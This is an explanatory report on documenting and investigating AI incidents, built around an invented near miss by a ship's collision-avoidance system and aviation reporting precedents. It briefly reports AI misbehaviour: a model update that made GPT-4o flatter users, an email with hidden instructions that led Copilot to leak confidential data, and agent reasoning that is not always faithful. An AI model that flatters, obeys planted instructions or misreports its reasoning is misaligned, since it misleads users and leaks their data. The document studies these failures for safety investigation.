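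Article 7.2, on maintenance, requires a record of each update that covers when it was made, what changed and why, who was notified, the new evaluation and validation results, and a reassessment of risk. An update that changes the operational context needs a new approval.

The eight entries are a good start, but they leave out the software version and the mode, and "reason of incident" has no place to record uncertainty about the cause. They also don't link an event to the update made in response. The sample event report calls for better radar filtering and retraining on noisy data, while the sample maintenance record, dated two weeks later, is about small vessels at night. These are only illustrations, but if real records looked like this, nobody could tell whether the event report had led to anything. A reference number shared by the two records would solve this.

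The format is most useful when someone reads it next to the risk assessment. Before a system enters service, Bureau Veritas expects an assessment that lists, for each risk:

- the hazard
- its causes
- its consequences, such as affected subsystems
- the mitigation layers, meaning the safeguards against it
- the severity, if possible

These correspond closely to the entries in the event report, so a reviewer can look for the row of the assessment that matches an event. If the whole row fits, the event is evidence of how often a foreseen hazard occurs. If the hazard is listed but the failure spread further than expected, or a safeguard had no effect, the row needs rewriting. If no row fits, the event has revealed a hazard nobody foresaw.

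The cargo ship would probably be a case of the last kind. The sample documentation lists four foreseeable malfunctions: misclassified objects, delayed detection, lost input data and delayed input data. None of these covers a boat that the system detects, loses while every sensor is working, and then detects again. The assessment needs a new row for the loss of an object already detected, and perhaps a new safeguard, such as an alarm whenever a nearby object disappears without explanation. In comparing the incident with the documentation, the reviewer would also find notes on the training data. In the sample, one dataset was recorded mostly in daylight and another contains few smaller vessels. Neither note proves the cause, but both are worth following up.

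The method fails if the rows are too broad. One row in the appendix lists "silent failure" as a cause of unexpected behaviour, with human supervision and alerts as the safeguards. Almost any missed object would fit that row. The cargo ship's event does, so a hurried reviewer could mark it as foreseen even though no alert sounded.

Operators also have to decide for themselves whether an incident should prompt this check. Bureau Veritas lists new regulations, a new operating environment and significant performance degradation among the reasons for a reassessment, but one serious event is not on the list. The Commission's template, by contrast, requires the provider to state whether it has reviewed the risk assessment, why not if it hasn't, and whether the assessment is still adequate.

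### How existing forms compare

General AI reporting forms are designed to cover a much wider range of products than ships. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025 that is meant to work across sectors and borders. The framework is one of the twelve forms that Longpre and colleagues audited.

| | Commission template | OECD framework | Dixon and Frase (CSET) | The twelve forms audited by Longpre and colleagues |
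|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Five sections, the first mostly administrative | 29 criteria, 7 of them required | Nine components, for regulators to adapt | From 4 to about 20 required fields, and from 7 to 53 in all |
| System | Exact product, with serial number and versions | Emphasis on use: autonomy, context, interacting systems | Documents describing the system, the model and its training data | Mostly the model's name |
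| Cause | Free text at first, root cause in the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance and human error | Technical factors separate from human and organisational ones | No common categories |
| Near misses | No category of their own | Included, as hazards | A type of event in their own right | Some forms accept only harm, others only vulnerabilities |
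| Main weakness for the cargo ship | No fields for operating conditions or affected subsystems | Many criteria for a first report | Describes the system as designed, more than what it did that night | Built largely for software and online services |

The Commission's form would identify the cargo ship's software precisely but provide only one text box for describing its behaviour, with a prompt for what went wrong, the effects and the "likely causality". Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance can produce uninformative reports. By contrast, the OECD and CSET approaches call for an analysis of causes and severity that few people could give on the first day. Dixon and Frase accept that some of the data the CSET approach calls for may emerge only through further investigation.

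A report form has to balance detail against simplicity. In consultations with 49 experts, Longpre and colleagues found that people who file reports wanted simplicity, while people who receive them wanted detail. Their form, FLARE-AI, has up to 30 fields. Six are required, and earlier answers determine which of the others appear. A shipping company could use a similar form and have the system fill in the version, time, position and mode automatically, so the officer would write only what the system can't record.

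### Five principles for an unfinished report

Sidhu and colleagues propose five principles for AI incident reports, all of which suit an event with an unknown cause:

- **Iterative.** Each report is marked as initial, follow-up or final, and a shared number links them.
- **Pragmatic.** The first report covers only what the reporter can reasonably provide, such as the system's identity, how people were using it, the approximate harm and any suspected causes. Detailed technical analysis can come later.
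- **Epistemically transparent.** Reporters mark their entries as known, estimated or unknown.
- **Unambiguous.** Questions are precise and suggest what to consider. Instead of asking for the "likely causality", a form can prompt for problems with data, the model, the wider system, the context of use or governance.
- **Analysable.** Software can read the reports, so that researchers can later sort and compare them.

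The third principle does the most to improve a first report. A blank field could mean that the writer didn't know, didn't look or didn't want to answer, whereas "unknown" is a clear answer that somebody can follow up. Writers who can choose "unknown" also aren't tempted to invent an answer to get the form accepted. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws complained about missing "unknown" options.

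Sidhu and colleagues' template has the three marks for dates, numbers of people and economic damage, but not for the model version or the conditions of use. It also requires the reporter to choose a type of harm and has no option for "none", which makes a near miss awkward to enter. For ships, the marks should apply to every entry.

### The cargo ship's initial report

Here is how the shipping company might fill in its first report, a few hours after the event:

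| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Initial report 2026-017, 18 November 2026. Follow-up due 21 November. Contact: fleet safety manager | Known |
| System | Collision-avoidance system, software version 4.2.1 | Known |
| Model version and settings | Not visible to the company. Provider to read them from the log | Unknown |
| Place | North Sea, 55°12′ N, 4°30′ E. Course steady, speed 12 knots | Known |
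| Sequence, from the ship's log (UTC) | 02:14:02 boat displayed about 750 m ahead. 02:14:10 boat disappears. 02:14:50 boat reappears | Known (distance estimated) |
| Sequence, from the control centre | 02:14:31 light seen on camera feed. 02:14:36 override and turn to starboard. About 02:16 vessels pass at 90 m | Estimated. Clocks not yet compared |
| Conditions | Night, steady rain | Known |
| Design domain | Visibility about 3 nautical miles (documented limit: more than 2). Manual allows night and rain and does not mention wooden boats | Visibility estimated, rest known |
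| Mode and human role | System steering without approval for each action. One remote operator supervising two ships | Known |
| Output | Boat shown, absent for 40 seconds, shown again. No alarm, no automatic turn, no fallback state. All sensors shown as working | Known |
| Where the fault arose | Somewhere between the sensors and the display | Unknown |
| Parts it reached | Display showed no boat. Course planner held its course | Known |
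| Safeguards | Worked: remote operator's watch, camera feed, manual override. Not triggered: collision alarm, fallback state | Known |
| Actual harm | None on the cargo ship | Known |
| | Fishing boat's skipper not yet reached | Unknown |
| Potential harm | Collision, with possible deaths. The system might have turned in time after the boat reappeared at about 450 m | Unknown |
| Cause | Unknown | Unknown |
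| Containment | From 03:10, remote operators steer by hand in darkness on all five company ships with version 4.2.1, until the provider advises otherwise | Known |
| Proposed correction | None yet. Provider to advise whether version 4.2.1 is safe to use at night | Unknown |
| Other installations | Four other ships in this company | Known |
| | Ships of other companies. Provider to check | Unknown |
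| Evidence | Radar, camera and system recordings saved at 02:50 | Known |

The provider can start work on this within the hour. It can find the relevant 40 seconds of the recordings, identify the model, and search for similar reports about version 4.2.1. It also has to answer a question before the next night, when five ships will again be operating in darkness.

Now compare a version that many companies would find more comfortable to send:

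> "During adverse weather the vessel's AI system failed to detect a small craft due to rain. The crew took appropriate action and no damage occurred. The software will be updated."

This is shorter and sounds more certain, but almost every phrase causes a problem. It gives no model version or time, so the engineers can't find the model or the recording. "Failed to detect" directs them to the wrong fault. "Due to rain" states a guess as a finding, and the engineers may spend weeks on rain filtering when the cause could be the wooden hull, the darkness or an unrelated software error. "The crew" leaves out that the only person who noticed was ashore, watching two ships. Nobody has asked the fishermen about damage. "Will be updated" promises a correction before anyone knows the cause, while the other four ships keep using the system.

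## How can the cause be established?

The cargo ship's initial report lists the cause as "unknown". In ordinary software, an engineer might trace such a failure to a specific line of code, such as a rule to ignore anything shorter than ten metres, and change it. A trained detection model has no such line, because it calculates each output from a great many of the millions of numbers set during training. No single number represents wooden boats. The model can also miss a wooden boat even if the code that does the arithmetic is flawless.

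Full access to a model may not be enough to establish the cause of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI had all the training records but could conclude only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined.

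Much of a collision-avoidance system is still ordinary code that reads the sensors, matches their timestamps and draws the display. A single faulty line in that code could be the cause, and engineers should check for one early because it is the easiest explanation to test.

### Trigger, mechanism and contributing factors

The trigger is the event that set off the failure, such as a burst of heavier rain across the camera. The mechanism is the process by which the trigger made the system lose a boat. Contributing factors made the failure more likely or worse but were not enough to cause it. Reporters tend to stop at the trigger because it is the easiest part to see, so they write "due to rain." The provider can't prevent rain, so it needs to know why the system lost the boat in it.

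The explanation could lie in any of seven places:

| Place | Possible explanation on the cargo ship | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Water on the camera lens, or a weak radar echo from a wooden hull | The boat is faint or absent in the raw recordings |
| Data | The training images included few small boats at night | The provider's dataset records, and misses in similar scenes |
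| Model | The boat's score fell below the threshold for display | Scores recorded before the system applied the threshold |
| Integration | The system combined radar and camera data badly, or out of step | The boat is present in one sensor's data but absent from the combined picture |
| Interface | The system still tracked the boat, but the display dropped it | A track in the log with nothing on the screen |
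| Procedures | The company used the system in conditions that nobody had tested | The manual, the test records and the risk assessment |
| Supervision | The remote operator was busy with her other ship | Control-centre logs of which screens she had open |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, sparse training data could have led to a low score, and a weak echo could have lowered it further. Supervision may explain why 21 seconds passed before anyone noticed that the boat had disappeared, but not why it disappeared.

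The IMO has two terms for failures that involve more than a broken part. A systematic failure results from inadequate work processes, such as releasing an update without testing it on small craft. A systemic failure results from flaws in the system's structure, including unforeseen interactions between parts. All the cargo ship's sensors appeared to be working, so it is reasonable to suspect a systemic failure first, and poor testing may have let it through.

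### What the recordings need to include

To choose between these explanations, engineers need:

- the radar and camera data as the model received them, because video compressed for a screen ashore may have lost the few pixels that mattered
- the system's outputs, meaning every object it tracked and every command it gave
- confidence values, including those for objects it did not display
- the exact software and model versions, preferably as copies of the files
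- the configuration, such as thresholds and sensor calibration
- alerts, including any that someone silenced
- changes of mode
- human actions, such as overrides and changes of screen

The confidence values are easy to overlook. If the display threshold is 80% and the boat scores 79%, a log of displayed objects looks the same as if the sea were empty. If the log also includes scores below the threshold, an engineer can see whether the boat's score fell gradually or dropped suddenly between two frames, and these patterns point to different mechanisms.

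These records have to be on a common clock. If the operator's computers and the ship's keep separate time, engineers can align them using an event that both recorded. The control centre logged the override at 02:14:36. Suppose the ship's log shows the same command arriving at 02:14:37. Unless the satellite link was unusually slow, the clocks agree to within a second or two, and the remote operator acted before the boat reappeared at 02:14:50, which the initial report could only estimate.

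### What the rules require

Section 9.10 of the MASS Code covers much of this list in general terms. It recommends that systems log data for analysing performance, failures and incidents, and keep it in electronic storage for at least 30 days. The log should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operation and automated decision-making where these apply. Data stored on board needs to be protected during an incident and retrievable afterwards. The rules for voyage data recorders, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, also apply.

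The section does not define a complete record of an automated decision. For a learned model, the closest thing to one is probably the inputs, the model file and the outputs, but the section does not mention any of these or a common clock. It gives the national administration and marine investigators access to the data on request but does not mention the provider, so a shipping company should agree on the provider's access by contract before an incident. Thirty days of data is also short for checking whether boats vanished before the last update, which may have been months ago.

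The EU's AI Act has a longer minimum period but is vaguer about content. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that are relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring after sale and to the operator's monitoring in use. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for certain biometric systems. Operators must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. If the model's scores are on the provider's servers and the camera images are on the ship, each company is required to keep only its own part of the record.

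Like Article 73, the logging articles don't apply directly to marine equipment, under the amended scope rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. According to a recital of the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sector laws will "in due course" include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. That range includes Article 12, which covers what a system must be able to record, but not Articles 19 and 26, which set the six-month retention period. Maritime law could therefore require an AI system to produce logs without requiring anyone to keep them for six months. For systems the Act does cover, the logging duty starts on the postponed 2027 and 2028 dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

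*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that common logging practice would fall short of the Act because logs of inputs, outputs and versions omit how people and the system shared the work. The paper proposes recording each transfer of authority, each point at which a person checked the system, attempts to repair a misunderstanding, and who made the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and a court case about an airline, but the proposal suits a control centre well. For the cargo ship, such a log would show when the remote operator last checked the display before 02:14:31.

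### Recorders for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN adopted more specific rules for road vehicles. They require automated vehicles to carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight, according to UN News (2026). One version of the rules is UN Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises its final edits. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

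The automated-driving recorder is separate from the crash recorder in conventional cars. UN Regulation 160 covers the minimum data that crash recorders collect about a crash and how that data survives it. The automated-driving recorder has a wider purpose. Under a UN framework document quoted in Doherty (2021), its data should help establish the cause of any crash, as well as the status of the driving system and the driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, an earlier regulation on automated lane keeping included requirements for such recorders.

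How much to record is disputed. An amendment to the draft regulation, described by GlobalAutoRegs, required images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The final edits in June changed the recording specifications again, so the window in force may be different. If the override on the cargo ship at 02:14:36 were the trigger, a recorder with this window would save images from 02:14:29 to 02:14:43. The boat disappeared at 02:14:10 and came back at 02:14:50, so the images would cover neither moment. A window that suits a car braking for a pedestrian is far too short for a ship, because dangerous situations develop much more slowly at sea.

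CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data retention would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. This concern applies to some extent at sea too, where eight cameras that each record at 5 megabits per second produce about 13 terabytes in 30 days. Part of the difficulty is that the same data has two uses. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, describe UN work on data for both safety monitoring and incident investigation. Monitoring needs a little data from every trip, while an investigation needs nearly everything from a few minutes. A ship could keep compressed video for the full 30 days and save the original sensor data from the ten minutes before and after any override or lost object.

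### A framework built for software agents

Ezell and colleagues offer the most detailed account of what investigators need in order to explain an AI failure. They wrote it for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. Their framework has three kinds of causal factor:

- System factors are present in every use of the agent: training and feedback data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
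- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did. It may have overlooked an input, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a good choice wrongly. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which immediately precede the harm. To trace a failure back along this chain, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools.

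Ezell and colleagues also separate what belongs in a report from what a company should keep in case an investigator wants it. The report should give the exact model and system version, along with settings needed to reconstruct the event, such as random seeds. Full logs can contain private data, so the company should keep them and share them on request. It should also keep a change log for each new version, covering training data, learning methods and surrounding code. For the cargo ship, the change log would probably be the most useful document the provider has.

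Public information may not be enough to establish the cause of an incident. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Nobody could tell from the public record whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request, or had distinguished them and followed them anyway. Those two failures might need different corrections.

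The framework fits a ship less well than an AI agent. An agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts, which gives investigators something to read, though this reasoning isn't always faithful to how the model reached its answer. A ship's detector usually leaves no written reasoning. An agent's inputs are also mostly text, which a log can preserve exactly, whereas a camera image is already an imperfect record of a wet night. None of the three kinds of factor clearly covers staffing, so an investigator would have to add that one person was supervising two ships. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that they have not covered causes specific to particular fields.

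The four cognitive errors are still useful for analysing incidents at sea. The system failed to observe the boat if the radar echo never reached the model, and failed to understand the echo if it received it but classified it as noise. Replaying the recordings can help show which error occurred.

### An investigation, step by step

1. *Preserve the evidence and the version.* The shipping company saved its recordings 36 minutes after the event. It also needs copies of the software, model file and settings before anyone installs an update or goes back to an older version, because either could overwrite them. Where Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies, the provider may also have to notify the authorities first.
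2. *Rebuild the timeline.* Engineers put the ship's log, the control centre's log and the raw sensor data on one clock, and mark any gaps.
3. *Replay the event.* They feed the recorded inputs to the same version, on the same type of computer, and check that the boat disappears again. If it doesn't, the recording or the test setup lacks something that mattered on the night, and there is little point in going further until they find it.
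4. *Vary one factor at a time.* They change the software version, or remove a sensor, and leave everything else alone. If they change both together and the boat stays on the display, they can't tell which change kept it there.
5. *Check similar events.* They search other logs for objects that vanished and came back. They also need encounters that went well, since a condition present on every bad night may have been present on most good ones too.
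6. *State confidence.* Each claim gets its own level, because the evidence for what happened is usually better than the evidence for why.

The provider will normally run the replays because it has the tools, but it also has an interest in the result. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings, and they recommend secure access for outside investigators when an incident is severe enough. After a near miss, a simpler safeguard is for the provider to agree on the tests with the shipping company beforehand and report every result. Otherwise an engineer could keep trying variations until one suggested that rain was the cause.

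### When a replay misleads

On a real ship, the system's commands change what its sensors pick up next, but a recording stays the same whatever the system does. Suppose the previous software version keeps track of the boat during a replay and orders a turn at 02:14:20. At sea, the cameras would turn with the ship and the boat would move across the picture. In the replay, the ship continues straight ahead until 02:14:36, when the recording begins to show the remote operator's turn. From 02:14:20 onwards, the software is therefore tested on images from a course the ship would already have left.

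The same problem affects the initial report's question of whether the system would have avoided the boat without help. The boat reappeared on the display 14 seconds after the remote operator ordered the turn. The turn may have caused this by giving the camera or radar a better angle. If so, the system might not have detected the boat again before a collision without the turn, and a replay can't rule that out.

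Engineers can investigate the cause with a closed-loop simulation, in which a computer generates new sensor data after every manoeuvre. The results are reliable only if the simulation represents rain, waves and wet wood accurately. Before relying on them, the provider should check that the simulator reproduces the recorded loss when the simulated ship follows the recorded course.

A replay can also differ from the original event for more ordinary reasons. A tracking system keeps data from the last few seconds or minutes, so a replay that begins at 02:14:00 may lack information that the real system had. A faster laboratory computer may process data that the ship's computer would have dropped because it couldn't keep up. A replay also can't reproduce the remote operator's reactions, since she might have looked at a different screen if the display had shown her something else.

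### Fifty replays of the cargo ship's recording

In the invented case, the provider has the sensor data but knows when each piece reached the ship's processor only to within a few hundredths of a second. Its engineers therefore replay the event 50 times for each setup, shifting the arrival times slightly in each run and using the same 50 sets of shifts for every setup. They start each replay ten minutes before the event so that the tracker has its normal history. They count a run as a loss if the boat leaves the display before 02:14:15. None of the setups orders a turn before then, so the recording is still a fair test.

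| Setup | Runs in which the boat disappeared |
|---|---|
| Version 4.2.1, all sensors | 46 of 50 |
| Previous version, all sensors | 2 of 50 |
| Version 4.2.1, no camera input | 3 of 50 |
| Previous version, no camera input | Not run |

Version 4.2.1 reproduces the failure in most runs, so the recording contains most of what mattered. The previous version usually keeps the boat when it receives the same images, and version 4.2.1 usually keeps it when it receives no images, so the failure depended on the new version and the images together. The difference between 2 and 3 runs is too small to support a conclusion.

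The replays without the camera are the most informative. Version 4.2.1 tracked the boat in 47 of 50 runs using radar alone, but lost it when the camera images were added. A missing radar echo is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the result suggests the problem is in how the update handles camera data. Perhaps version 4.2.1 treats a dark picture with no visible boat as evidence that the radar echo is noise. The replays are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

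Several other explanations also fit. The provider may have retrained the model, changed a threshold or introduced a programming error in how the software matches camera frames to radar sweeps. The four runs in which version 4.2.1 kept the boat show that timing matters, but not how. Engineers could learn more by running the old model file in the new software, if the two are compatible. Removing the camera may also have switched the system into a separate radar-only mode with its own settings. To check this, engineers could leave the camera input on but feed it pictures of empty sea. If the boat still disappears, the fault is probably in how version 4.2.1 handles a picture without a boat. If the boat stays, that night's images need closer study.

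The replays also don't show how common the problem is. All 50 are of the same encounter, so losing the boat in 46 of them does not mean that version 4.2.1 loses 92% of small boats at night. To estimate that rate, the provider would need recordings of many encounters, including uneventful ones. The test doesn't show that the previous version is safer overall either, since the update may have corrected other faults. The previous version might also have lost the boat shortly after 02:14:15, when the count stops.

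The rain is still unexplained. Every replay used the same rainy recording, so the results can't show whether the boat would have stayed on the display on a dry night. In the final report, rain should remain under conditions. If the provider ran no further tests, the cause entry could read:

| Part of the cause | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Version 4.2.1 lost the boat when it used camera data together with radar. The probable cause is a change in how the update handles camera data | High that camera input contributed to the loss in this event; moderate that the change in handling explains it |
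| Evidence | Boat lost in 46 of 50 replays with version 4.2.1, in 2 of 50 with the previous version, and in 3 of 50 with version 4.2.1 without camera input. All replays used one recording, with small timing variations | Known |
| Trigger | Something in the camera input at about 02:14:10. Effect of rain, darkness and the boat's appearance not tested | Low |
| Contributing factors | No alarm when a nearby object disappeared from the display, which left detection to the remote operator | High |
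| | One remote operator supervising two ships. No evidence yet on whether this delayed her response | Unknown |
| Not established | Which change in the update was responsible; how often the failure occurs; whether the ship would have avoided the boat without the override | Unknown |

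## How does aviation report and correct failures?

The replays gave the cargo ship's provider a probable cause, but somebody still has to decide whether the fault is dangerous enough to fix on every ship, and then make the shipping companies install the fix. Civil aviation has had rules for both steps for decades. An aircraft manufacturer is in much the same position as an AI provider. It usually holds the official approval for the aircraft's design, so it can change it, but it often learns of a failure only because an airline reports it.

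### One fault, from the cockpit to the fleet

In an invented case, an airliner is descending through 1,900 feet when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, suddenly shows almost zero. The automatic throttle reduces power as it would just before touchdown. The captain sees the speed falling, pushes the throttles forward and lands normally.

She then makes two records. The first is an entry in the technical log, which lists the aircraft's defects. An engineer has to repair or formally defer each defect before the next flight, and in this case replaces the altimeter that night. The second is an occurrence report to the airline's safety department. Only this report describes what the throttle did, which could happen on any aircraft of the same type.

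The airline passes the report to the national aviation authority. EU airworthiness rules also require the airline to inform the design-approval holder, which can compare the event with reports from other airlines. Several airlines may have replaced the same unit without knowing that others had too.

Part 21, the EU's rules on aircraft certification, governs how failures in service are reported and corrected. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, lists the steps in the 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning. The design-approval holder collects and analyses data from service, reports potentially unsafe conditions and investigates them. If a condition proves unsafe, EASA decides what must be done and by when, and issues an airworthiness directive.

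The manufacturer usually writes the technical instructions first, in a service bulletin. A bulletin is normally only a recommendation, but an airworthiness directive can make the same work compulsory. If the airline hasn't done the work by the deadline, the aircraft is not allowed to fly. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually publishes a proposed directive for comment first, but it can skip the comment period in an emergency. *FAA Proposes Torque Inspection AD For 980 Airbus Helicopters* (Comoglio, 2026) describes a typical proposal, in which a flawed coating on a small part that holds a nut in place could let a main-rotor control disconnect.

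The altimeter fault is modelled on a real one from 2009, when a faulty radio altimeter led the automatic throttle of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 to cut power on approach to Amsterdam. The crew noticed too late, and nine people died. Dutch investigators found that crews had seen similar faults before and had not reported all of them, which made the danger harder to recognise.

### The European reporting rules

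The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) governs occurrence reporting in civil aviation. It defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. The captain's event therefore qualifies even though nobody was hurt, whereas the AI Act's "serious incident" requires actual harm. According to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*, a separate implementing regulation lists the occurrences that people must report. Each organisation must also run a voluntary reporting system for anything else that someone considers a hazard.

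Companies have a duty to report, and so do captains, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers, certain airport and ground-handling staff, and people who design or manufacture aircraft and their equipment. If an engineer at the altimeter's manufacturer finds the weakness in a test, she must report it even if no airline has complained.

The deadlines run as follows:

- A person has 72 hours after becoming aware of an occurrence to report it, normally to their own organisation.
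- The organisation then has 72 hours to report it to the national authority, or to EASA if EASA approved the organisation. The authority may therefore first hear of an event six days after the captain noticed it.
- If the organisation's analysis identifies a risk, it must send any preliminary results and planned action within 30 days of the person's report.
- Final results are due as soon as they are available and, in principle, within three months.

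These deadlines cover the analysis, but there is no fixed deadline for the repair. An organisation has to take corrective action "in a timely manner" and monitor whether it works. If the authority finds the action inadequate, it must make sure the organisation does more. Organisations also have to regularly tell their staff what they did about reported events.

#### Data fields and coding

Every stored report needs a headline, a file number, the date and place, a category, a narrative, an event type and a risk classification. For aircraft, it also needs the model, serial number, registration, operator, phase of flight and whether the weather was relevant. Staff at an authority may enter "unknown" if nobody supplied the information, but they should avoid this where they can and complete the field later.

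The compulsory fields include the date but not the time or the software version. The missing version matters less than it would on the cargo ship because the serial number can be used to find the airline's maintenance records, which should show the software installed. But those records will show which version of a trained model was installed only if each new version gets its own entry.

Databases have to be compatible with the EU's reporting software, ECCAIRS, and with ADREP, a set of categories from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Because reports are coded the same way, an analyst can search for altimeter faults across countries without reading narratives in twenty languages. National authorities send their reports to a European Central Repository within 30 days of entering them.

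Manufacturers may request information from this repository about their own equipment, and can receive it regularly in anonymised form. Similar access would help an AI provider recognise a fault that ten operators had each seen only once. But if its model was supplied inside another company's product, the provider would have difficulty finding the relevant reports unless they identified the model.

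#### Risk classification

Since 2023, authorities have used a common European scheme to rate occurrences. The rating depends on how bad an accident could have been and how close the event came to it, judged by which safeguards were left. An event with no injuries can therefore rank above one with a minor injury. For the altimeter fault, an analyst would consider how many people were on board and what would have prevented a crash if the captain had been looking elsewhere.

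#### Protection for people who report

Article 16 protects both the person who reports and anyone the report mentions. Names may not go into the national databases. Employers may not penalise staff because of what a reporter supplied, and authorities may not use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. EU countries also may not prosecute unintentional breaches they know of only through a report.

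The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. It is also subject to national criminal law, and victims can still sue. Under the regulation's principle of "just culture", people are accountable for gross negligence but not for decisions in line with their training and experience. Whether the same protection would work for AI incidents depends partly on who in an AI company has reason to fear reporting.

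### How the American rules compare

The US divides the duty to report failures between airlines and design-approval holders. Under 14 CFR 121.703, airlines file service difficulty reports about listed failures and any other defect they think has endangered or may endanger an aircraft. They may not withhold a report because information is missing, and they must send a supplement when they learn more. Under 14 CFR 21.3, the design-approval holder reports failures that led to certain listed occurrences, such as a flight-control malfunction that interfered with normal control.

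| Who reports | Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU airline | Regulation 376/2014 | 72 hours after the airline becomes aware |
| EU design-approval holder | Part 21 | 72 hours after it identifies a possible unsafe condition |
| US airline | 14 CFR 121.703 | 96 hours after the end of the daily reporting period |
| US design-approval holder | 14 CFR 21.3 | 24 hours after it determines that a reportable failure occurred |

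The American deadline for manufacturers, which looks the strictest, starts only when the manufacturer has decided that its product failed. A company that takes three months to decide can still report on time. The AI Act has a similar weakness for providers, although its outer time limits reduce it.

### Confidential reports and accident investigations

Some people won't tell their employer or the regulator about a mistake, however good the legal protection. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for them, with money from the FAA. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their accounts to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may phone the sender for details, but they remove identifying information before adding the account to a public database.

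The FAA may not use these reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. Pilots who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they filed a report within ten days and have no recent violations. This gives people a selfish reason to report, which probably contributes as much to the system as goodwill does.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is good at revealing confusing procedures, misleading displays and errors that left no trace in the aircraft. It can alert the FAA or a manufacturer, but it can't order a repair. Its reports can't show how common a problem is, because they are voluntary.

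Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country where an accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, may each send a representative. Unlike people who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), investigators have access to the wreckage and the flight recorders. They aim to prevent accidents and leave decisions about blame to the courts.

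Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. They can recommend safety measures at any point. The recipient has to reply within 90 days but doesn't have to comply, so a recommendation becomes binding only if an authority such as EASA or the FAA acts on it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea after a flight-control function pushed its nose down, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after the same function pushed its nose down, killing all 157 people on board. In the 132 days between the accidents, the reporting system identified the danger and warned every airline that flew the aircraft.

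The function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional automation and involved no machine learning. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. It used one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilots had countered it. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

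#### What the crew reported the night before

The Lion Air aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight. Mechanics had just installed a replacement sensor, which read 21 degrees too high. After take-off, a stall warning shook the captain's control column continuously and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. With help from an off-duty pilot in the spare seat, the crew switched off the electric motor for the tail and flew on to Jakarta.

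The captain's log entry mentioned disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. It left out the continuous stall warning and the use of the cut-off switches. Engineers worked on the faults he had listed and released the aircraft, and the next crew took off without knowing how the previous crew had saved their flight. Indonesia's investigators listed the incomplete entry among the contributing factors. They also found that the earlier flight had been a serious incident that the airline should have reported to them.

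A complete log entry might have kept that aircraft on the ground, but it would have helped other crews less because nobody at the airline knew that MCAS existed.

#### What Boeing and the FAA did next

Boeing, the FAA and the investigators shared information quickly after the crash. Boeing sent a bulletin to airlines on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the next day, nine days after the accident. The directive correctly warned that a single false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down movements. It gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots to recognise the problem and use the cut-off switches, as an existing emergency procedure required. Neither the bulletin nor the directive named MCAS, but Boeing described the function to airlines on 10 November. On 28 November, the investigators published the flight-recorder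 data in their preliminary report.

These measures were only containment, so safety still depended on pilots diagnosing the fault in time. The correction was new software, which Boeing was still preparing when the second aircraft crashed.

According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, an FAA analysis from December 2018 predicted about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the design. The FAA judged that the directive reduced the risk enough for the time being, so it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

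#### Why the warning was not enough

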